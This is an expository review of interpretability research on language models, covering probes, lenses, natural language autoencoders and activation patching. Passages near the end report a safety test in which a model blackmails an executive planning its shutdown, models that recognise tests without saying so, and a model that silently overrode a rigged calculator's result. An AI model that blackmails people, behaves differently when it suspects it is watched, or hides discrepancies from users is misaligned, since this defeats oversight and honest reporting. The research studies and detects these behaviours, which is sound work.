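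To test whether the model uses these regions, Rana took wrongly answered questions and shifted their states:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Late in the network (at 90% of its depth), this shift corrected 83% to 97% of the answers, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. But the successful shifts were nearly half the length of the state, and so close to the output that they may have produced the answer directly. The contrast between layers is better evidence. In Llama-3.2-1B, shifts of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the layer of the jump but at most 2% before it. Rana suggests that the answer only reaches the final position at the jump and overwrites anything added earlier, but has not tested this.

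### What a question requires and what it leaves out

A model may also need to work out what kind of task it faces. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each query three yes-or-no labels: whether answering it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They trained probes on 1,600 queries and tested them on 920 others. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of the test queries, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

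Baselines given only the text scored 83% to 86%, so most of the labels can be predicted from the wording. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote 220 misleading queries. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the query already contains the answer. On these queries, the probes' accuracy fell to 58% to 62%, and the text baselines' fell to 36% to 39%. The hidden states thus contain information beyond the wording, but far less than the probes' headline accuracy implies.

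When Choo and colleagues asked the models to label the same 920 queries in words, the models got only 54% to 69% right. The researchers describe the information the probes found as "structured but silent". However, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, whereas the models were given written definitions and four examples. Some of the definitions are conventions that a model could easily apply differently. For example, "find a hotel" counts as only seeking information, even if the user plainly means to book one. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same 1,600 examples scored 83% without using the models' hidden states, so much of the gap between the probes and the models' answers may come from the training examples. The study also didn't test whether models use the information when they choose tools.

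Other probes are used to detect questions that are ambiguous or leave out something essential. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions with clarified versions, and their probes distinguished the two with 91% to 97% accuracy. A single neuron carried most of the signal in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three did in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering only those three neurons made Llama decline to answer, or ask for clarification, on 52% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions it had previously answered.

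The probes may be detecting a question's length rather than its ambiguity, because clarifying a question usually makes it longer, for example by adding "in Russia" to a question about who was president in 1989. The "neurons" here are single entries of the hidden state, averaged over all the tokens. A few entries of the residual stream take much larger values than the rest. If such an entry is large only at the first token, averaging divides it by the number of tokens, so the result measures length. That would also explain why the signal appears within the first five layers. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with earlier methods for detecting ambiguity, but a comparison with a classifier given only the question's length would be more informative. The steering direction mixes ambiguity with declining, because it contrasts ambiguous questions that the model declined with clear questions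 that it answered.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls on six recent open models. It reports AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one (0.5 is chance). Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set. One of the two sets consists of pairs of nearly identical problems, and a bag-of-words classifier did worse than chance on it. This is good evidence that the hidden states reflect missing information. The evidence is much weaker for questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, because bag-of-words alone scored 0.94 on them.

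The same probes failed in conversations where the user revealed a task's details one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, they indicated too early, typically by one or two messages, that the model had enough information. Probes trained on conversations did better, but when the team compared states from the same point in a conversation, a bag-of-words classifier did about as well.

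Detecting missing information did not reliably lead to better answers. Kamiński and colleagues made four models ask a clarifying question whenever a probe indicated that something was missing. This raised the final success rate in two models, lowered it in one (Qwen3.5-9B) and made no clear difference in the fourth. Even with perfect detection, Qwen3.5-9B did no better than without any intervention. Models seldom ask clarifying questions on their own. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two human annotators judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague queries needed a clarifying question, but Qwen3.5-27B asked one for 2% or fewer.

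### When a probe picks up something else

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may only correlate with the property researchers want to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that identified the type of reasoning behind a problem with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the problem's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

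Testing a probe on held-out wordings won't reveal this error if all the wordings share a format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined a probe meant to distinguish test questions from real users' requests. When the researchers rewrote real requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Making the requests sound more academic had almost no effect. The researchers fixed the probe by training it on examples in which format didn't predict the label.

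Testing a probe on a different dataset can also show that it detects only a correlate of what it was meant to find. Cho and colleagues' probes for correct answers scored an AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on datasets they had not trained on, and training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and Pacchiardi (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with a different task, predicting from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. A probe trained on trivia also worked on other factual datasets, but did poorly on questions requiring mathematical reasoning. It may therefore detect whether the model recognises the subject, which would help with trivia but not with arithmetic.

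### Why a model may not use what a probe can decode

A probe may detect the right property even when that property has little influence on the model's answer. Ding and Zhang tested models on questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained their probes only on questions that agree with common sense. In every model tested, the probes recovered the answer the prompt supported on at least 96.9% of 80 fictional-world questions, while the models' own yes/no answers were right on only 35% to 53%.

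Erasing the relevant direction from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B removed 96% of the difference between its outputs for paired questions with cause and effect swapped, so the direction helps the model tell those questions apart. But pushing the state along that direction barely changed the answers, possibly because a learned association between smoking and cancer outweighs the direction's effect. Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with the state from a matched common-sense question (activation patching) corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, though this may have just carried over the other question's answer.

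Information can also be present at a position where it no longer affects the answer. In the image models studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the final layers hold an accurate count at the positions of the objects, but attention apparently no longer carries it to the position that produces the answer. In a language model, a probe at the word "Kenya" could likewise succeed in a late layer after attention has stopped carrying information from that position.

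A probe's direction can combine information the model uses with information it mostly does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* decomposed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a few active features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affected the margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features still had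 some effect.

A model can answer two wordings of a question differently even when the same value can be read from its hidden states. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a counting task in five wordings. The correct answer was 10, but the model answered 14 to the original wording, 8 to two others and 10 to the remaining two. The researchers read the state just before layer 26 with a lens, which translates hidden states into vocabulary words. The lens gave 10 for both the original wording, which the model answered with 14, and a "how many" wording, which it answered correctly. For the other wording that the model answered correctly, the lens gave 8.

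## Translating hidden states into words

A probe detects one property, and researchers have to choose that property in advance and label examples of it. A lens turns a hidden state into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, so it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Some newer tools describe the state in whole sentences.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, treats the state after layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

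$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling. The method assumes that the direction for "Africa" at the last layer already stands for "Africa" at layer $\ell$. This is roughly true in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In earlier layers the top-ranked tokens are often meaningless fragments.

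Researchers can use a lens to compute the margin between two answers at every layer and see where the margins for two wordings of a question diverge. *Hallucination-R1*, which trains a model to write rewordings that cause errors, does this for one pair of questions. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the margin increasingly favoured the right answer for the original question but shifted towards the wrong answer for the reworded one.

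The comparison illustrates the method, but a single pair can't show where wordings usually diverge. The late divergence is also hard to interpret, because the logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. Even if the model had misread the reworded question near the start, the margin would separate only once an answer began to form, which Rana found happens about half to two thirds of the way through the network. A late divergence could therefore result from either a misreading or a failure to recall the fact.

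### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, instead of relying on the logit lens's assumption. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

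Imagine adding a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it can alter the final vector at any position $t' \ge t$. For a small enough $\delta$, the effect is proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

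The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in entry $j$ of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{samples},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

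To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the usual last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over many prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept with how the concept is used in that prompt. Pushing the state towards Kenya should make "Africa" more likely in "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and "Nairobi" more likely in a question about capitals. Across many contexts, the shared effect is that the model becomes more likely to say "Kenya" at some point, and averaging preserves this effect. Including later positions also helps, since a model can have a concept ready to use without being about to say it.

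Researchers had already tried correcting the logit lens by training a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. This tuned lens predicts the output well but tends to miss intermediate steps. On one prompt, the model had to compute the intermediate answer "Mars" to reach the final answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Of the three lenses, the J-lens recovered known intermediate steps best, although it was the worst at predicting the next token.

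The J-lens still gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or hold them in a form the lens can't read. In *Circuits Updates*, an October notice of early results, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. The new version groups similar hidden states, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also computes gradients differently and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens.

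### What appears while the model reads

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 peaking in successively later layers.

The question a model is asked also affects which concepts appear as it reads. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same unfinished passage after two different questions. When asked for the next word, the model chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was never among the lens's top ten words. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, related words appeared at three positions in the passage. The model must have used the grammar in both cases to choose a suitable word, so a concept's absence from the lens doesn't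 show that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

Another experiment suggests that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word partway through the network. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state was a similar blend. From about 38% of the way through, it was usually close to the state that one country alone would have produced, and a small change in the blend could abruptly switch it to the other country's state. This measurement didn't rely on the J-lens. But real text never contains blended embeddings, and the model may resolve a question differently when the ambiguity comes from its grammar or context.

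The clearest effect of training on how a model reads a user's message comes from a comparison of a base model with the version trained to act as an assistant. A user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". These are the top words at "is", before the user has made any request:

| Model | After 1,000 mg, a standard dose | After 8,000 mg, an overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Base | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
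| Trained assistant | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The trained model seems to assess the dose as it reads, and the base model shows no sign of this. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top while the trained model was reading the message, but in the base model they mostly rose only once the reply began. Two other sets, of ten and seven prompts, showed the same pattern. These samples are small, and the base model may have had the information in a form the lens doesn't detect. Kwon's probes could identify what a sender wanted even in base models.

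A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. "Kenya", "continent" and "Africa" could all rank highly whether the model was retrieving Kenya's continent or an African country. The lens has one direction per token, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for about 12,700 common words by averaging hidden states from passages written to lead up to each word. The extension can identify longer words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

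### Reusing a concept, and taking it away

If "France" in the J-lens is the concept the model uses, replacing it with "China" should change the answers to many different questions. Each word $w$ has a lens vector $v_w$, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To swap two words, the researchers put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

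$V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ holds two numbers, the amounts of "France" and "China" in the state. The function $\sigma$ swaps them and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every position over a range of layers, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead.

Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the intended answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked best, succeeding 42 times out of 48. Month and animal swaps together succeeded 34 times out of 96, and number swaps never did. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens to begin with. Number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the lens's space, or because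 the lens vectors for number words don't match the directions the model uses.

Another swap shows that the model can use a concept for some tasks and ignore it for others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the instruction:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
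| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, now with a French sentence added, switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, "Spanish" or the equivalent appeared in the lens about equally often for every task, although the first four tasks depended on it and the last two barely did. So even a lens built from causal effects can show a concept that has little influence on the current answer.

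The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of a hidden state that a few lens vectors can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states but has a disproportionate effect. For 90 prompts like the one about the spider, the researchers built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part, which made up most of the direction, did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

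They also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a given text, or judging sentiment and grammar. But its accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression, and it also did much worse on translation, summarising and open trivia questions. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

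The researchers conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and more automatic processing does not. They compare the J-space's function to that of the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the human brain at once, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. But the tasks the model could still do with the J-space suppressed also share a simpler feature, which is that the model could choose its answer from the prompt or a few fixed labels. Performance fell on the trivia questions, although they call for recall more than reasoning. Suppression may therefore harm any task in which the model has to supply the content itself.

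### Descriptions in whole sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the restriction to single tokens by having a language model write the description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it, $z$. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the error

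$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer what a plausible description looks like.

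The two models might develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which means the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also ran five tests in which they knew roughly what a hidden state should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little, as in a classification test where the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

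Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. In one example, Opus 4.6 had a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. This suggests that the description captured something the model was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

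The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. On average, removing a false claim harmed reconstruction less than removing a true one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

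All these checks compare a description with the text of the prompt, so they can't show whether a claim about the model's reasoning is right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore does not call even a wildly implausible description false, because the description might still describe part of the computation. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the hidden state doesn't contain.

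Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses and check them by other means. In one audit, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate trace of its features supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model gave 491 instead of the tool's 492, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch at that point and hadn't planned to hide it.

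### Taking a query for a test

Using both tools, researchers have found signs that a model suspects a test when it doesn't say so. In a well-known safety test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the early part of the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They compared these results only with those of the unmodified model. Removing unrelated directions in separate runs would show how much of the rise came from lost suspicion and how much from general disruption.

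Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged a transcript as showing suspicion if the NLA's description of any sampled token referred to a test. This flagged two real programming sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Some descriptions named the benchmark. But in the blackmail test, the measure flagged suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, so it misses some cases.

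A score based on the J-lens mostly agreed with the NLA, ranking a position that the NLA had flagged above an unflagged one 85% of the time. Both scores also tended to fall when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. But the rewriting also changed the format. In one example, a chemistry problem with lettered options became a chatty message from someone in a lab. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that a probe for the same property had mostly learned to recognise formats. These results don't rule out the same explanation, though a model might itself use format to recognise a test.

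### An English message answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English that they were in despair at three in the morning, unable to sleep and drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model answered entirely in Russian, beginning with the words for "I hear you".

The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as Russian before the seemingly obvious cue, the word "vodka", appeared. They suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and almost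 never mentioned other foreign languages.

The fixation seemed too strong for such slight cues, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers untranslated, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language from whatever traces remained. They searched the data and found such examples. They had started from the NLA's descriptions and found a fault they didn't know about, which is much better evidence than a plausible description alone. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

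The timing is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues later had an automated investigator examine the same transcript with the J-lens, and it found no specifically Russian words before "vodka". This doesn't refute the NLA's account, because the investigator had only the top 25 tokens at one layer, and a model can use information that never appears in the lens. The champagne test doesn't confirm the account either, because it shows only that the model didn't need the word "vodka", and the cue could have come later in the message. The verbalizer also began as a copy of a Claude model. If that copy had learned from the same faulty examples, it might have inferred "Russian" from a hidden state that contained information only about a sleepless night and a mother in the next room.

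## Changing internal states to find what controls the answer

A probe or lens can detect several things in one hidden state, such as the country in the question, the task and a half-formed answer. To find out which of them the answer depends on, researchers change the state partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue. In activation patching, the most common version of this experiment, they replace the state with one from another run of the same model.

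### Activation patching, step by step

For example, the researchers run the question "What continent is Japan in?" and save the hidden state at the question-end position after layer 32 of 36. They then run "What continent is Angola in?" up to layer 32, replace its state at that position with the saved one, and run the last four layers. If the margin between "Africa" and "Asia" barely changes, the difference between the two states has little influence on the answer from that point on. If the model now ranks "Asia" above "Africa", the difference does affect the answer.

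Wei and colleagues made this swap in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for 96 questions, and the model switched its answer to the other country's continent every time. We learn very little from this, because the saved state contains everything the model has computed about Japan by layer 32, probably including the answer. Researchers therefore usually patch something smaller, such as the output of one attention head or a single direction in the hidden state.

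Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give an example for attention heads. A clean prompt lists "hot → cold" and "big → small" and then asks for the word that goes with "clean". The corrupted version lists "house → cold" and "eagle → small", so its examples no longer reveal that the task is to give antonyms. The researchers insert a head's average output from clean runs, $\bar a$, into the corrupted run and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes:

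$$\text{effect}(a) = P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{corrupted},\ a := \bar a) - P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{corrupted})$$

A head with a large effect can supply something the corrupted prompt lacks. Averaging the head's output over many prompts makes it less likely that the head is just carrying over the answer to one of them.

To make random edits that serve as controls, Wei and colleagues draw a vector $\epsilon$ of random numbers and scale it to the length of the intended edit $\Delta h$:

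$$\Delta h_{\text{random}} = \lVert \Delta h \rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}$$

They do this eight times for each question. If $\Delta m$ is the margin the right answer loses, averaged over all questions, the effect they report is

$$E = \Delta m_{\text{edit}} - \max_{j=1,\dots,8} \Delta m_{\text{random},j}$$

A positive effect means that the intended edit did more damage on average than any of the eight random edits. In Kwon's steering experiment, the best of 48 random directions did nearly as well as the intended one, which shows why it matters to compare with the strongest control and not just the average.

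Beating random edits is still a fairly easy test to pass, because Qwen's hidden states have about two thousand dimensions and a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any particular direction the model uses. Passing the test shows that an edit changed something the model relies on, but not that the researchers have identified what it was. A harder control would be an edit of the same length along a different direction that the model also uses.

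### Separating the request from the content

Early experiments of this kind tried to find where a model stores facts. In 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, added noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject until the model no longer gave the fact, then restored hidden states from an undisturbed run. Restoring states at the subject's last token in the middle layers made the model give the fact again, and the researchers could replace a fact by editing the weights of an MLP in those layers. A year later, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* traced how the fact reaches the position where the answer starts.

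Wei and colleagues argue that this work did not separate the request, which specifies the fact to retrieve (Angola's continent, not Japan's), from the content (Africa). Comparing countries on different continents changes both, so the researchers had to separate them mathematically.

The researchers first asked about six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe, using the wording "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each question and averaged the states for each continent. The three averages define a plane, and a matrix $P$ projects any state onto it. The researchers treat a state's position on this plane as its continent content.

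For the request, they took pairs of other countries, such as Angola and Japan, and subtracted one country's state from the other's. They removed the part of the difference that lies in the content plane. They also removed a direction $\eta$ that distinguishes asking for the first of two listed items from asking for the second, which they had fitted on a separate task with made-up labels. The remainder, scaled to length one, is the request direction $r$:

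$$d = (I - P)(h_{\text{Angola}} - h_{\text{Japan}}), \qquad r = \frac{d - (\eta \cdot d)\,\eta}{\lVert d - (\eta \cdot d)\,\eta \rVert}$$

The researchers built $r$ from the first wording only and tested it on two others, "On which continent is Angola located?" and "What continent is Angola in?" In each new wording, let $b$ be the midpoint between the Angola and Japan states. The edits are then

$$\alpha = r \cdot (h - b), \qquad h_{\text{delete}} = h - \alpha r, \qquad h_{\text{reverse}} = h - 2\alpha r$$

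Deleting the request moves the state halfway along $r$ towards the other country's state, and reversing it moves the state all the way to the other country's side. Neither edit changes the part of the state at right angles to $r$.

### What deleting and reversing the request did

Wei and colleagues chose layer 32 for the edit and layer 36 for measuring its effect on content, using three pairs of countries. They then tested that choice on 24 new pairs. Qwen answered all 96 of these questions correctly before any edit. The effects below are net of the strongest random control, with 95% intervals in brackets:

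| Edit at layer 32 | Margin lost | Content score lost at layer 36 | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the request | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.0) | 1,103 (−62 to 2,134) | 0 of 96 |
| Reverse the request | 7.2 (5.4 to 8.6) | 6,271 (3,408 to 8,771) | 15 of 96 |

The content score measures how much closer a state is to the right continent's average than to the other continent's, in squared distance, so its size can't be compared with the margin's. Reversing the request clearly moved the later content towards the wrong continent. Deleting the request clearly reduced the margin, but may not have affected the later content. The researchers therefore conclude that the request direction can steer which fact the model forms, but they don't conclude that the model needs it to do so.

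The sign of $\alpha$ showed which of the two countries a question was about even when the direction $r$ came from a different wording. This held for every question at every layer. Part of the difference between asking about Angola and asking about Japan therefore stays the same when the wording changes. The test is fairly easy, though, because it only has to distinguish two known countries, and $r$ comes from the same two.

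The request was readable from the first layer, but editing it affected the answer only from layer 28 onwards. The request grew from about 1% of the hidden state's length in the first twelve layers to 1.4% at layer 21 and 10% at layer 28. The content developed over the same layers, with the state closer to the right continent for 70% of questions at layer 21, 97% at layer 28 and all of them from layer 33. So the model does not seem to finish specifying the request before it starts retrieving the fact.

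The latest layers are a problem because, by layer 36, the "request" direction very probably contains part of the answer. Layer 36 is the last, so an edit there can change the margin only by moving the state along the direction that separates "Africa" from "Asia", apart from a small effect of the final rescaling. Yet deleting the request there reduced the margin more than random edits did. An overlap between the request and the answer would not be surprising, because the researchers removed only a two-dimensional plane fitted to six countries, and they acknowledge that it does not capture everything the model represents about continents.

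### From depending on the request to depending on the content

A second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. Each prompt lists two countries, such as Kenya and then China, and asks for the continent of either the first or the second. Wei and colleagues averaged the states for "first" requests and subtracted the average for "second" requests, again removing the content plane and the made-up-label direction. Each continent appeared equally often in both groups, so differences between continents should mostly cancel. The result is one global request direction for all pairs of countries.

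The researchers fixed an earlier and a later set of layers for each of three models, then tested them on 48 new countries. All three models answered all 192 questions correctly. The table shows the margin lost when the researchers deleted the request or the content, again net of the strongest random control:

| Model | Request, earlier layers | Request, later layers | Content, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
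| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.52 (layers 29 and 31) | −0.16 (32 and 34) | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.28 (layer 24) | −0.15 (25 and 30) | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 (layers 15 and 24) | −0.01 (28) | 8.3 |

The sizes are comparable within a row but not between models. A negative number means the deletion did less damage than the strongest random edit. In each model, the answer depended on the global request direction only in the earlier layers. In the later layers, it depended heavily on the content. Wei and colleagues call this shift a handoff. The request remained readable after the model stopped relying on it.

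Two further checks in Qwen support this interpretation. Later layers might have restored the request after it was deleted, so the researchers deleted it again at every layer from 32 to 36. This removed only 0.21% more of the original margin than deleting it once. They also split the six fitting examples into "first" and "second" groups in nine incorrect ways. Averaged over layers 29 and 31, the direction from the correct split did more damage than any direction from the incorrect splits. This is a stricter control than random noise because the incorrect directions also come from real differences between the model's states.

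However, the handoff applies only to the global direction. When Wei and colleagues built a separate request direction for each pair of countries in the same task, deleting it in layers 32 to 36 still reduced Qwen's margin by about 3.1. But these deletions were about five times as long as those along the global direction, so the researchers can't say whether the direction or the length made the difference. A simpler explanation may be that the pair-specific directions also contain information about the countries. A direction that contrasts Kenya with China can include the difference between Africa and Asia, which the global direction averages out. If so, the model does stop relying on the instruction to pick the first or second country, and deleting a pair-specific direction in late layers reduces the margin mostly by removing information about the answer.

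The evidence for the handoff in Qwen also depends on a small effect of the global direction in the earlier layers. That effect was no longer clearly above zero in this last comparison, which used higher numerical precision and fewer variations of the questions.

### Differences between Qwen, Gemma and Llama

The results were much more similar across models for the content than for the request. When the answers were continent names, deleting the content had a consistent effect from layer 27 of 36 in Qwen, layer 18 of 34 in Gemma and layer 14 of 28 in Llama, and the effect lasted to the final layer in each model.

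Llama never showed a sustained effect of the request. The effect in the table above is small, comes from two separate layers, and appeared in only two of four refits of the direction on different examples. Gemma's effect was much larger and appeared in all four. In a stricter analysis, Wei and colleagues required an effect in both groups of test countries and on at least 80% of the questions. For continent names, Gemma met this standard at one layer, while Llama and Qwen met it at none. The paired task therefore generally gives weak evidence for a stage at which the request controls the answer, and the evidence is weakest for Llama. Llama might still represent the request in a form that a single direction at one position doesn't capture.

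To test whether the content is more than a preference for a particular word, the researchers asked for answers as adjectives ("African") or as arbitrary codes defined in the prompt ("dax" for Africa). They then shifted the state from one continent's average to another's, using averages from questions answered with nouns. The shift carried over to adjectives in all three models. It also carried over to one of the five code schemes that Qwen could use correctly, but to none of the four that Llama could use or the two that Gemma could use.

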